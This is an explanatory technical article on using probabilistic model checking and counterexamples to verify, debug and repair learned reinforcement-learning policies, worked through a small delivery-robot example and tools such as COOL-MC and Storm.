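# Using probabilistic counterexamples to debug and repair learned reinforcement-learning policies

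## Learned policies, Markov models and limits on unsafe probability

A probabilistic counterexample is a part of a probabilistic model that by itself makes a bad event more likely than a stated limit allows. Engineers use it as evidence of how a system fails. When the system is a policy that a computer has learned by trial and error, the counterexample can help a developer find the decisions behind the failures and repair the policy.

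Counterexamples of this kind belong to probabilistic model checking, which uses algorithms to compute the probability of an event in a mathematical model instead of estimating it from test runs. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) dates the earliest of these algorithms to the 1980s, when researchers mainly wanted to show that randomised algorithms were correct. The method also came to be used in safety engineering, because technical standards often state an acceptable probability or rate of failure. In an early case, analysts checked two airbag system designs against such standards and identified the causes of the violations. More recently, the field has grown closer to reinforcement learning, which often uses the same models.

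### Reinforcement learning and its environment

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour so as to collect more. The result is a policy: a rule that picks an action in each state. Here the policy is usually a neural network. Its input is the current state, as a list of numbers known as features (position, road surface, battery level), with no record of earlier states. Training aims at the highest expected discounted reward, which is the average over runs of

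r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

The environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a finite set of states, a start state, a set of actions available in each state, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. MDPs can describe serious problems such as sepsis treatment. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) analyses an MDP that other researchers had built from about 17,000 intensive-care records. Its actions are drug and fluid doses, and each run ends in survival or death. A much smaller MDP is enough to show how the methods work.

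A delivery robot starts in state s0 and drives to a fork in its route. The fork is either dry (s1) or icy (s2), and in either state the robot can go fast or slow. Going slow on ice drains the battery and leads to a third decision state, s3.

| State | Action | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| s0, start | drive | s1 with probability 0.6, s2 with 0.4 |
| s1, dry fork | fast | crash 0.05, goal 0.95 |
| s1, dry fork | slow | crash 0.04, goal 0.96 |
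| s2, icy fork | fast | crash 0.25, goal 0.75 |
| s2, icy fork | slow | s3 with probability 1 |
| s3, low battery | push on | crash 0.4, goal 0.6 |
| s3, low battery | charge | crash 0.02, goal 0.98 |

Every run that does not crash reaches the goal. The owner will accept a crash probability of at most 0.05.

Developers usually write such an environment model in the PRISM language, one command per state and action. The command for driving fast on ice would be:

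`[fast] s=2 -> 0.25:(s'=crash) + 0.75:(s'=goal);`

The condition before the arrow fixes where the action is available. After the arrow come the possible next states with their probabilities.

### From a policy to a crash probability

Suppose training has produced a policy that picks fast at s1, fast at s2 and push on at s3. The robot never makes the last choice, because it enters s3 only by going slow on ice, which it never does under this policy.

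Once the policy fixes the action in every state, the MDP has no choices left and becomes the induced Markov chain. If T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, then under policy π the chain moves from s to s′ with probability T(s, π(s), s′). For a neural policy, a tool builds this chain by querying the network in each state the robot can reach.

The probability of a path through the chain is the product of the probabilities along it, as Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues (2014), in *Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models*, set out. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, its reachability probability, is the sum over all the paths that end there for the first time. The robot's policy has two:

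- start, dry fork, crash: 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03
- start, icy fork, crash: 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10

Together they give 0.13, more than two and a half times the limit.

In a larger chain the robot might circle back to earlier states, and infinitely many paths can then end in a crash, so a model checker solves equations instead of listing paths. Let x(s) be the probability of a crash from state s. It is 1 in a crash state, 0 wherever no crash can follow, and everywhere else the average of x over the next states, weighted by their probabilities. Storm, the open-source model checker used in much of the work on learned policies, solves such equations to a default precision of 10⁻⁶, according to *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026). So "exact" results in this literature are free of sampling error, but they apply only to the model as written and don't establish whether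 real ice causes crashes a quarter of the time.

The same calculation also yields the lowest crash probability that any policy can achieve. Work backwards, and take the safest action at each state. In s3 that is charging, with a crash probability of 0.02. Going slow on ice therefore also leads to a crash with probability 0.02, against 0.25 for going fast. On the dry fork, slow is slightly safer than fast, at 0.04. The minimum is

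0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.032.

A policy that remembered past states or sometimes chose at random could not do better than this, because for plain reachability a fixed choice in each state is always enough to attain the optimum. Volk and colleagues point out that this is not true for some other questions, such as reaching a goal before a running cost exceeds a budget.

The minimum matters for debugging because it shows whether the robot exceeds its limit because of the policy's decisions or because of risk that no policy could avoid. At a minimum of 0.032, the limit is attainable, so the policy is at fault. If the minimum had been 0.06, no repair to the policy could have met the limit, and the owner would have needed a different robot or route.

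An older benchmark result shows how a raw probability can make a near-optimal policy look poor without that comparison. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a tool that connects learned policies with Storm, and tested it on Frozen Lake, a small game in which an agent crosses slippery ice. The trained network fell into the water with probability 0.18, which left almost nothing to repair. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) reports that the best possible policy reaches the goal with probability 0.822, so any policy that always ends at the goal or in the water must fall in with probability at least 0.178.

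### Stating the limit in PCTL

Model checkers need the requirement in a formal language. The usual one is probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, which dates from the 1990s. In PRISM's notation the owner's limit is:

`P<=0.05 [ F "crash" ]`

The letter F stands for "eventually", so the formula holds if the probability of ever crashing is at most 0.05. A safety limit is an upper bound like this on the probability of reaching an unsafe state. PRISM's manual page *The P operator* explains that on an MDP the formula must hold for every policy. On an induced Markov chain, it applies to only one policy. Writing `P=?` in place of the bound returns the probability itself, which is 0.13 for the robot's chain. On the whole MDP, `Pmin=?` returns the lowest probability any policy can achieve, which is 0.032.

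"Eventually" is a special case of a second operator, "until", written U. A path satisfies `a U b` if b becomes true at some point and a holds in every state before that. Suppose the owner also dislikes low batteries, and asks for the probability of

`!"low_battery" U "goal"`

meaning that the robot reaches the goal and never has a low battery on the way. The trained policy manages this with probability 0.87. The safest policy manages only 0.576, since it sends every icy run through s3. A developer with both requirements would have to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

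Checking an "until" property can also reveal failures that a check on the final outcome would miss. In the paper on weight-space programming, Gross had language models write the weights of six networks that drive a simulated taxi, and all six complete two jobs with probability 1. He then checked whether they complete both jobs without ever carrying a passenger with fewer than four units of fuel before the jobs are done. Four of the networks met this stricter requirement. The other two met it with probability 0 because no one had specified a fuel reserve for them.

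Both operators accept a step bound. `F<=2 "crash"` covers crashes within the first two transitions, and in the 2022 experiments Gross and colleagues used this kind of bound to compute a 0.02 probability of a blackout within 1,000 steps of a simulated electricity grid. A bound that is too short misses later crashes. For example, a robot that goes slow at both forks and then continues with a low battery has a 0.024 probability of crashing within two steps, well below the limit. The third step adds 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, for a total of 0.184, which is worse than the trained policy.

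### Why a reward cannot replace the limit

An alternative is to subtract points for crashes during training, without using probabilities. If a crash subtracted one point, nothing else changed the score, and γ were 1, the expected reward would equal minus the crash probability, and perfect training would find the policy with a crash probability of 0.032.

But the owner also wants parcels delivered quickly. Once the reward also favors speed, the crash penalty determines how much crash risk the robot accepts to save time. Suppose the robot loses 10 points for the extra time it takes to go slow on ice and then charge, and β points for a crash. It then loses 0.25β on average by going fast on ice, and 10 + 0.02β by taking the detour. The detour is better only if β exceeds 10/0.23, or about 43.5. With a penalty of 40, a perfectly trained robot still speeds across the ice, and its crash probability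 is at least 0.124 whatever it does on the dry fork. The owner could not tell this from the penalty alone. In the weight-space paper, Gross makes the general point that a penalty trades collisions off against progress and cannot enforce a bound on their probability.

Raising the penalty until the problem goes away may require large coefficients, which can make training noisier and the resulting behaviour too cautious, according to *CSPO* (2026), a paper on training under constraints. Other methods put the constraint itself into the objective and adjust the penalty during training. This is better, though *FAITH* (2026) observes that safety and performance still compete within the same optimisation. With either approach, the developer has to check the resulting policy.

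Some rewards do lead to the safe policy. With a penalty of 50, for example, the robot's reward favours the detour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that for any policy with one fixed action per state, some reward makes that policy optimal. They also prove that, outside degenerate cases, no single reward can rank all policies the way a limit does. Under a limit, policies with fewer crashes rank higher until the bound is met, and after that only the other goal counts. Skalse and Abate care about the whole ranking because training in complex environments rarely finds the optimum, so the reward also has to order the imperfect policies that training might produce.

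The robot is small enough to show the impossibility directly. Consider the choice between fast and slow on the dry fork:

- If the robot speeds on ice, switching from fast to slow on the dry fork lowers the crash probability from 0.13 to 0.124. Both values break the limit, so the safer choice, slow, ranks higher.
- If the robot goes slow on ice and charges, the same switch lowers the crash probability from 0.038 to 0.032. Both values meet the limit, so only speed counts, and fast ranks higher.

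The reward after the dry fork does not depend on what the robot would have done on ice. Any reward function must therefore favour the same choice in both cases, but ranking policies by the limit on unsafe probability requires opposite choices.

### Why one crash does not refute the limit

In ordinary model checking, a single crashing path is a counterexample to the requirement "never crash". If the requirement instead limits the probability of a crash to 0.05, it allows one crash in twenty runs on average. Ábrahám and colleagues explain that refuting this requirement takes a set of crashing paths whose total probability exceeds 0.05.

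Road tests are a poor way to judge a policy's crash probability because they can make it look too high or too low. The safest possible policy, with a crash probability of 0.032 per delivery, has a 96% chance of crashing at least once in 100 deliveries. The trained policy, with a crash probability of 0.13, has about a one in four chance of completing ten deliveries without a crash.

A path in the model has a known probability, unlike a logged crash. In the robot's case, the icy path has probability 0.10, which is enough on its own to exceed the limit. A single path is seldom enough in real models. Han, Katoen and Damman (2009), in *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking*, warn that even the most probable path may fall far below the limit, and their experiments typically needed an excessive number of paths to exceed it. Many of these paths can also be nearly identical, so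 a developer learns little from reading them one by one. *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking* (2008) had already described this similarity as a difficulty.

The robot's developer now knows that the policy crashes with probability 0.13, that the limit is 0.05, and that some policy achieves 0.032, but not where the fault lies. To find it, the developer needs to know which runs make up the 0.13, which decisions along them could have been different, and which inputs lead the network to choose fast on ice. The developer also needs to work out what to change, given that slowing down on ice would send the robot into s3, where the network chooses to push on.

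## Building and checking the Markov chain that a neural policy induces

The robot's crash probability of 0.13 came from a Markov chain small enough to work out by hand, but for a larger model, a program has to build the chain. Developers later search the same chain for counterexamples, so any mistake in it affects the debugging. COOL-MC, a tool Gross and colleagues introduced in 2022, builds such chains for neural policies, and case studies from 2026 still use the same basic procedure.

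### Building the chain state by state

COOL-MC takes a PRISM model, a trained policy and a PCTL property. It does not build the whole MDP first. Instead it runs a depth-first search that grows the chain one state at a time, which Gross lays out in pseudocode in the sepsis paper:

1. Begin at the start state.
2. If the search has already visited the state, or the state's future cannot affect the property, go no further from it.
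3. Otherwise add the state to the chain and attach its labels.
4. Query the network for an action.
5. Look up that action in the PRISM model and copy its transitions, with their probabilities, into the chain.
6. Repeat from step 2 for every state that those transitions lead to.

When no new states remain, COOL-MC passes the finished chain to Storm, which computes the probability.

For the robot, the search starts at s0, where the only action is to drive, and adds the transitions to s1 and s2. At s1 the network outputs "fast", which leads to the crash and goal states. The search doesn't continue past either state, because by then the robot has either crashed or reached the goal. It then expands s2 in the same way and never reaches s3. Ignoring loops at the crash and goal states, the chain has five states and six transitions, compared with six states and 13 transitions in the full MDP.

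The chain leaves out s3, so it doesn't show what the network would do there. A developer who makes the robot go slow on ice has to rebuild the chain to see the network's bad choice in s3.

Because of the second test in step 2, the same policy can give chains of different sizes for different properties. In the bridge maintenance study, Gross needed 27,856 states to compute the probability that a bridge ever fails, but only 5,174 for the probability that one ever falls into poor condition, because that search can stop much earlier in a bridge's decline.

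Labels make the chain easier to question. A PRISM model may identify its states by bare numbers, so a developer who wants to ask about icy states needs a label for them. COOL-MC can also label each state with the action that the policy picks there. On the robot's chain, the query

`P=? [ F ("icy" & "fast") ]`

returns 0.4, the probability that the robot ever speeds on ice.

### Why the network can have any architecture

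Storm explores the model and calls a Python function at each state. The function feeds the state to the network and returns an action. The builder uses only the network's outputs, so it works with any number of layers and any type of neuron, and the first release already worked with several training algorithms. However, these outputs give no information about groups of similar states, so the builder has to query the network separately in every state that the policy can reach.

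For training, COOL-MC can present the PRISM model as an environment for OpenAI Gym, a standard programming interface for reinforcement learning, and simulate it without storing the whole MDP. A developer can also train in another Gym environment and use the PRISM model only for checking. In that case, Gross and colleagues assume no formal relation between the two environments. The computed probability applies to the PRISM model, even if the ice in the training environment is more slippery.

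According to its documentation, COOL-MC can also check policies during training, by default every 100 episodes (runs from start to finish). After each check, it saves the policy only if the checked probability has improved. These checks take time, so the documentation recommends training for reward alone at first.

The observation function turns a state of the model into the list of features that the network takes as input. In the robot's PRISM code, the icy fork is `s=2`, but the network's input might be position, road surface and battery level. In the sepsis model, the function turns a state number into 47 clinical measurements. In many other models, the PRISM variables are already the features, and the function passes them on unchanged.

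An observation function can also omit part of the state. If the robot had no surface sensor, the network would receive the same input in s1 and s2 and would pick the same action in both. The chain would still contain them as separate states with their own crash probabilities, so the result would remain exact for a robot without that sensor.

### When the network picks an unavailable action

A neural network usually has one output for every action in the model, including actions that the current state does not allow. In the bridge study, an action is a maintenance plan for three bridges, and a plan is unavailable when it costs more than the remaining budget. If the network picks an unavailable plan, COOL-MC substitutes the first available action in lexicographic order, which, given the study's action names, is the plan to do nothing on any bridge.

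The substitution can decide whether a policy passes. Suppose a retrained robot goes fast on the dry fork and slow on ice, and then outputs "slow" again in s3, where the only actions are "charge" and "push on". "Charge" comes first alphabetically. COOL-MC would therefore check a policy that charges and would report a crash probability of 0.038, which is within the limit. But if the real robot's controller ignores invalid commands and keeps driving, the robot in effect pushes on. Its crash probability is then

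0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.19.

The checked policy is the network together with the rule that replaces its invalid choices, so the result applies to the deployed system only if that system uses the same rule. It would help if papers reported how often the rule applied. A developer can avoid the problem by writing a model in which every action is available in every state. The COOL-MC documentation also suggests this, but because it improves training. The tool can also subtract points for invalid choices during training, though this does not guarantee that the policy stops making them.

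### Sizes and times

Gross and colleagues tested the procedure in 2022 on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. In their taxi benchmark, a car has to deliver two passengers without running out of fuel. In the collision benchmark, an agent moves north, east, south or west on a grid and tries to avoid two moving obstacles. If the grid is slippery, the agent sometimes stays where it is, with probability 0.1 in the larger tests.

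| Model | MDP states | MDP transitions | Chain states | Chain transitions | Build (s) | Check (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 39,608 | 252 | 507 | 5 | under 1 |
| Collision 10×10 | 1,077,628 | 118,595,768 | 1,000,000 | 29,256,683 | 3,106 | 226 |
| Collision 11×11 | 1,885,813 | 211,956,692 | 1,771,561 | 52,433,826 | 3,909 | 314 |
| Collision 12×12 | 3,148,444 | 359,797,152 | 2,985,984 | 89,198,366 | 6,619 | failed |

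The taxi policy completed both jobs with probability 1 and never ran out of fuel. For the collision policies, Storm computed an expected 471 steps before a collision on the 10×10 grid and 546 on the 11×11 grid.

Building the chain took nearly all the time. The 10×10 chain took 52 minutes to build and under four minutes to check. The 12×12 chain took almost two hours to build, but the check then failed. The largest grid the laptop could handle without running out of memory was 11×11.

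The collision chains have nearly as many states as the MDPs but almost exactly a quarter of the transitions. The one million states are the 100 × 100 × 100 ways to place an agent and two obstacles on a grid of 100 cells, and the larger chains follow the same pattern. The policy does not control the obstacles, so every arrangement remains possible. There are fewer transitions because the policy picks only one of four actions in each state.

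Holding a policy fixed always removes the transitions that belong only to the actions it rejects. It removes states only if the policy can prevent the system from reaching them. In the sepsis model, all 717 states remained, while the transitions fell from 112,821 to 35,045. A blood bank's orders have much more influence on what happens next, and in Gross's platelet study the number of states fell from 1,684,220 to 5,209.

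The size of the chain also depends on how the policy behaves. The COOL-MC documentation describes another policy for the same 10×10 grid, trained for only two episodes, whose chain has 100,000 states and took 96 seconds to build. One would expect that many states if the agent visited only ten of the 100 cells. This agent collided after 291 steps on average, much sooner than the better-trained agent, so a small chain does not mean that the policy is good.

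The full 10×10 MDP was too large for Storm on the same laptop. Without it, Storm cannot use the usual method to compute the best value that any policy could achieve. The developer then knows that the agent lasts 471 steps on average, but not whether it would last 500 steps or 5,000 under the best policy.

### Policies that choose at random

Many training algorithms, including the popular proximal policy optimisation (PPO), produce a stochastic policy: one that gives each action a probability and then draws one at random. The original COOL-MC handled such a policy by always following its most probable action. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, replaced this shortcut with an exact method. Their builder follows every action that has a probability above zero. It then averages over the actions:

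P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · T(s, a, s′)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and T is the MDP's transition probability. The result is again an ordinary Markov chain.

Suppose the robot always goes fast on the dry fork and charges in s3, but on ice it goes slow with probability 0.7 and fast with probability 0.3. The chain then moves from s2 to s3 with probability 0.7, to a crash with 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075, and to the goal with 0.225. From the icy fork, the total crash probability is 0.075 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.089, and for the whole trip it is

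0.03 + 0.4 × 0.089 = 0.0656.

This exceeds the limit of 0.05. The shortcut of assuming that the robot always goes slow on ice would have given 0.038, which is within the limit.

Gross and Spieker found an extreme case of this in a simplified version of the Atari game Crazy Climber, where a climber has to avoid falling objects. Following only the most probable actions gave a collision probability of 0, although the real policy collided with probability 1. Their query had no step limit, and in a game that goes on indefinitely, even a small chance of a bad move can make a collision certain. In two other games, the shortcut and the exact method agreed to the precision reported.

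The shortcut of modeling only the most probable action in each state is acceptable if the deployed system also takes that action every time. Developers can often deploy a policy this way, and for Crazy Climber doing so would apparently have removed the risk altogether, but they should check whichever version they intend to run.

Exactness increased the size of the Crazy Climber chain from 8,192 states to 40,960, and the total time from about two and a half minutes to 22. In all the published comparisons, the stochastic policy's chain had as many states as the full MDP. This is expected, because the output layer of such a network normally gives every action a nonzero probability.

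### Permissive policies and uncertain inputs

A developer can also use COOL-MC to check what happens when an input is imprecise. The tool turns the trained policy into a permissive policy, which allows several actions in a state without giving them probabilities. For example, if a fuel gauge cannot distinguish levels 8, 9 and 10, the permissive policy allows every action that the network would pick at any of those levels, with all other features unchanged.

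Some choices remain open, so the result is a small MDP instead of a chain. Storm computes the lowest and highest probabilities over those choices, and these probabilities serve as best-case and worst-case bounds.

A robot that goes fast when the road is dry and slow when it is icy, and charges in s3, crashes with probability 0.038 if its surface sensor is reliable. If the sensor cannot distinguish dry from icy, the permissive policy allows both speeds at both forks. The crash probability then ranges from a best case of 0.032, when the robot always goes slow (as it would with a sensor stuck on "icy"), to a worst case of 0.13, when it always goes fast (as it would with a sensor stuck on "dry"). The limit of 0.05 lies between these values, so the developer cannot tell whether the robot is safe with this sensor. It would be safe if the worst case were below 0.05 and unsafe if the best case were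 above it.

In the 2022 taxi experiments, the bounds were closer together when the permissive policy grouped fewer fuel levels. Gross and colleagues also tried feature remapping on the taxi, for example by giving the network a fuel level of 6 whenever the actual level was from 6 to 10. Remapping leaves a single action in each state, so it gives one probability instead of two bounds. It suits a developer who knows exactly how the input will be wrong.

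### Language models as policies

Because the builder needs only an action for each state, the policy doesn't have to be a network trained by reinforcement learning. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, used language models instead. One function turns the state into a written prompt with the rules of the task and the current values, and another extracts an action from the model's answer. If the answer contains no valid action, the second function can fall back on a default. In symbols the policy is

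π(s) = O(f(I(s)))

where I writes the prompt, f is the language model and O reads the answer. The result applies to all three together. A reworded prompt makes a different policy, and the developer has to check it again.

Language models normally pick their words partly at random, so the researchers fixed the random seeds to get the same answer to the same prompt every time. They could not use the method for stochastic policies because Ollama, the program they used to run the models, did not give them the word probabilities.

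Most of the five small open models tested, which had between 1.5 and about 7 billion parameters, did badly. On Frozen Lake, four of the five fell into the water with probability 0.96 or more, compared with 0.18 for a trained network. Three of the five ran out of fuel with probability 1 in a taxi task whose prompt gave only the car's position and fuel level. These results date from 2025 and don't show how the much larger models of late 2026 would perform.

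Mistral 7B never fell into the water on Frozen Lake, but it stayed safe by not moving far enough to reach the goal. Its chain had only four states, and the shortest route to the goal on that 4×4 grid passes through seven cells. A check of the probability of reaching the goal would have returned 0, which is a good reason to check task performance as well as the safety limit.

In another case, DeepSeek-R1 avoided running out of fuel, but two of its answers were invalid and its chain had only six states. Its apparent success therefore depended partly on the default action, much as with the robot's invalid command in s3.

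Speed is also an obstacle. The DeepSeek model, which reasons at length before it answers, took more than four hours on the 17 states of Frozen Lake and had not finished a stock-trading task after five hours. Gross's later weight-space method avoids this delay because the builder queries only the small network whose weights the language model has written.

### MoGym and Bacci and Parker's abstraction

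Like COOL-MC, the 2022 tool MoGym trains policies on a formal model and then checks them, but it uses models in JANI, a file format that several model checkers can read. The documentation of Momba, the Python package that contains MoGym's programming interface, describes one checking function for PyTorch neural networks and another for any Python function that returns an action. MoGym, too, can therefore check very different kinds of policy. During training, it subtracts 100 points by default for an invalid action, the same penalty as for reaching a dead end.

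The two tools differ mainly in how they arrive at a probability. MoGym estimates it from many simulated runs, with a statistical margin of error. It does not have to store the chain, so a model like the 12×12 collision grid need not exhaust its memory, but the developer is left without a complete chain to search for a counterexample. Gross and colleagues also point out that MoGym lacks permissive policies and feature remapping. When its developers wrote the documentation, the checking functions required a special version of the Modest Toolset, which was not open source.

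Neither approach gives guarantees for every state of a system with continuous states, such as a car that can have any position and speed. Edoardo Bacci and David Parker worked on this problem in several papers between 2020 and 2022. Gross and Spieker describe Bacci and Parker's method as dividing the infinite state space into finitely many regions and working out what the network could do anywhere within each one. The 2022 version produces a model with probability intervals instead of exact probabilities.

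In a variant of the robot example, iciness is a continuous quantity, and the network's probability of going fast ranges from 0 to 0.3 within one region. If the rest of the model is unchanged, the robot's crash probability lies between 0.038 and 0.0656. The limit of 0.05 falls inside this range, so the analysis cannot determine whether the robot meets it. Splitting the region into smaller ones narrows the intervals and may give an answer. Bacci and Parker's method repeatedly refines its regions, using samples to improve the precision.

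The result covers every state in a region, including states that no simulation has visited. To get it, the method translates the network's internal calculations into an optimisation problem with both integer and continuous variables. This restricts the types of network it can handle, and Gross and Spieker argue that the method scales poorly to networks with many layers and neurons. COOL-MC, by contrast, can handle a network of any size, but someone first has to reduce the continuous system to a finite number of states, and the guarantee applies to the reduced version.

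### Limits that remain in 2026

COOL-MC still requires a finite set of actions. For a drug dose or a steering angle, the developer must choose a few fixed levels, and the check cannot cover the values between them.

The policy also has to be memoryless. A network that stores earlier inputs might go fast on its first visit to a state and slow on its second, so no single action would be correct for that state in the chain. Gross suggests adding the relevant history to the state. This works in principle but can multiply the number of states. If the policy depends on the last three readings of a sensor with ten possible values, each original state can become as many as 1,000.

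Even for a policy without memory, the number of states is the most serious limit. Enlarging the collision grid from 10×10 to 12×12 adds 44% more cells but triples the number of states. A 20×20 grid would have 400³, or 64 million, states. Building that chain would take around 39 hours at the speed of the 2022 experiments, which was about 2.2 milliseconds per state. Faster hardware could shorten this time, but the chain would still have to fit in the computer's memory, and the laptop used in 2022 could not check a chain with three million states.

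## What counts as a counterexample for one fixed policy

The induced chain contains every way the robot can crash under its trained policy, but a developer can't read all of a chain with a million states. A counterexample is a smaller part of the chain whose crash probability already exceeds the limit. It can be given as a set of runs or a set of states.

### A set of runs

Han and colleagues use the word "evidence" for a single run that begins in the start state and ends the first time it reaches an unsafe state. For a limit λ, a counterexample is any set C of these runs whose probabilities add up to more than λ:

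Σ P(run) > λ, summed over the runs in C

The robot's chain contains two such runs: start → icy fork → crash, with probability 0.10, and start → dry fork → crash, with probability 0.03. At the owner's limit of 0.05, the icy run is a counterexample by itself, but the dry run is not. If the owner raised the limit to 0.12, neither run alone would exceed it, and the only counterexample would be the two runs together, with a total probability of 0.13.

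A counterexample is minimal if no other has fewer runs. It is smallest if it also has the highest probability of all the minimal ones. At a limit of 0.02, either run alone would be a minimal counterexample, but only the icy run would be smallest.

A program can find a smallest counterexample by listing crashing runs from most to least probable and stopping once their total probability passes the limit. Han and colleagues treat this as a route-finding problem. They give each transition of probability p a length of −log p, so the most probable run becomes the shortest route and standard algorithms can find the next shortest ones in order.

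Loops make such lists long. Suppose the robot's wheels spin on ice: at each step it stays at the icy fork with probability 0.9, crashes with 0.025 and reaches the goal with 0.075. The total risk from the icy fork is still 0.25, but there are now infinitely many icy crashes, with probabilities 0.01, 0.009, 0.0081 and so on. The smallest counterexample for the limit of 0.05 has four runs, the dry crash and the first three icy ones:

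0.03 + 0.01 + 0.009 + 0.0081 = 0.0571

The three icy runs differ only in how long the wheels spin. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) uses a similar loop to argue against using sets of runs as counterexamples.

Loops are also a reason to state the limit as "at most" rather than "less than". Han and colleagues prove that a broken "at most" limit always has a finite counterexample. If the limit were "less than 0.13", the robot with spinning wheels would break it, but proving the violation would require the complete, infinite set of crashing runs.

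### A critical subsystem

A counterexample can instead be built from selected states. A subsystem consists of the start state, some other states and the transitions between them, with their original probabilities. It is critical if the probability of reaching an unsafe state without leaving it exceeds the limit.

For the limit of 0.05, the robot's smallest critical subsystem is {s0, s2, crash}. It keeps the transition from s0 to s2, with probability 0.4, and the transition from s2 to the crash, with probability 0.25, so the crash probability is 0.10. The probabilities out of s0 and s2 are deliberately not scaled back up to 1, because that would make a crash look certain. For the limit of 0.12, the subsystem also needs s1, so it includes every state except the goal.

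Ábrahám and colleagues describe how to find a smallest critical subsystem by optimisation. Each state s has a variable x(s), which is 1 if the subsystem keeps the state and 0 otherwise, and a variable p(s) for the crash probability from s inside the subsystem. A solver minimises

Σ x(s) − ½ p(s0)

under these conditions:

- p(s) = x(s) for every unsafe state
- p(s) ≤ x(s) and p(s) ≤ Σ P(s, s′) p(s′) for every other state
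- p(s0) > λ

The sum counts the states. The other term always contributes less than a single state does, so it only breaks ties, in favour of the higher crash probability.

If the wheels spin on ice, the smallest subsystem is still {s0, s2, crash}, because the loop is on s2, which is already included. This subsystem leaves out the dry fork, which the smallest set of runs included. Two correct tools can therefore return different evidence for the same violation. Ábrahám and colleagues warn that, in general, a smallest subsystem does not have to contain a smallest set of runs.

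Finding the smallest critical subsystem can take a long time. Funke, Jantsch and Baier proved in *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints* (2019) that the problem is NP-complete even for chains without loops. Developers can often accept a subsystem that is small but not minimal. One search method in *The COMICS Tool* (2012) collects the states on the most probable runs until they form a critical subsystem, and *SWITSS* (2020) offers both exact and approximate methods. Both tools work on ordinary Markov chains, such as the one a fixed policy induces.

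### Evidence about some other policy

Model checkers can also produce counterexamples for the whole MDP, which are easy to mistake for evidence against the trained policy. On an MDP, the limit must hold for every policy, so one policy that violates it is enough. The counterexample consists of that policy and a set of its crashing runs. A common method starts from the worst possible policy, which the model checker can compute along with the maximum probability of a crash.

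The robot's worst policy goes fast on the dry fork, goes slow on ice and then continues with a low battery. Its crash probability is 0.19, the same as in the earlier case where the controller ignored an invalid command. For the limit of 0.05, the smallest run-set counterexample is a single run (start, icy fork, low battery, crash) with probability 0.16. The trained policy never produces this run, because it goes fast on ice. A developer who took the run as evidence against the trained policy might penalise going slow on ice, which every policy within the limit has to do. The search would return this run even if the developer had trained the safest policy, because the MDP does not depend on the trained policy.

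The run is still useful because it reveals a potential problem at s3, where the trained network would continue. That is evidence about a possible repair, but it doesn't explain any of the current 0.13.

Ordinary queries can mix up policies in the same way. Volk and colleagues analyse Orchard, a children's game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. Under a policy chosen to win the game, the players pick all the cherries in time with probability 0.77. Querying the full MDP for the same probability gives 0.91, because the result is for a policy chosen to pick the cherries in time.

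Networks with memory have a related problem. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its method with a simpler test that fills the network's memory with random values. The simpler test found far more violations, but many were spurious because most of the random memory contents could not arise from any real history.

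### A failing simulation run

A single crash, whether in a simulator or on the road, does not refute the limit. At most, it is one of the runs that a counterexample could contain. Nearly a quarter of the robot's crashes (0.03 out of 0.13) happen on the dry fork, so a developer who investigated the first crash in the log could easily spend time on a run that does not break the limit.

Successful runs can mislead even more. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) studies policies that learn from an expert's demonstrations. In its 8×8 grid, the expert's policy enters an unsafe area within 64 steps with probability 24.6%, yet all 10,000 demonstrations avoid it. The demonstrations therefore presumably include only successes, which Zhou and Li say is common when people demonstrate a task. A policy that learned from these demonstrations entered the unsafe area with probability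 82.6%.

### What the published tools extract

Zhou and Li's own remedy uses a counterexample in the strict sense. They check each new policy in the chain it induces and, if the policy breaks the limit, extract a minimal set of unsafe runs for the learner to avoid.

Ji and Filieri (2023), in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)*, search an MDP instead. They build a small abstract model from the agent's experience so far and use mixed-integer optimisation to find a near-minimal part of it that breaks the limit. The agent can then practise in that part. The solver selects actions as well as transitions, so the counterexample may include actions that the agent would not take.

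This could happen in the robot example with a limit of 0.12. The trained policy breaks that limit, but showing this takes four transitions, two for each crashing run. A run in which the robot goes slow on ice, pushes on and crashes takes only three. If every transition had the same weight, the solver would return this run, even though the policy never produces it.

Ji and Filieri make counterexamples less likely to include actions the agent would not choose by lowering the cost of actions it currently rates highly. If the agent already meets the limit, every counterexample must include such actions, whatever the costs. Their method avoids most of these cases by searching only when the agent's recent failures suggest that it is over the limit. The approach suits an agent that is still exploring and may try any action again. To judge a finished network, a developer should first restrict the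 model to the actions the network chooses, then run the optimisation on the resulting Markov chain.

Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning*, build the induced chain and list every state and action that can lead to a violation in the next step, but they don't compute a counterexample from the chain. They ask a language model for a better action in each listed case. The list is easy to produce and includes improbable failures that a minimal counterexample would leave out. But it covers only the last decision before a violation. If the robot's charger were broken, pushing on would be the only action in s3. The list would contain that forced move, but not the earlier decision to go slow on ice. Gross and Spieker acknowledge that their repairs work only for mistakes that the policy can fix one state before the violation.

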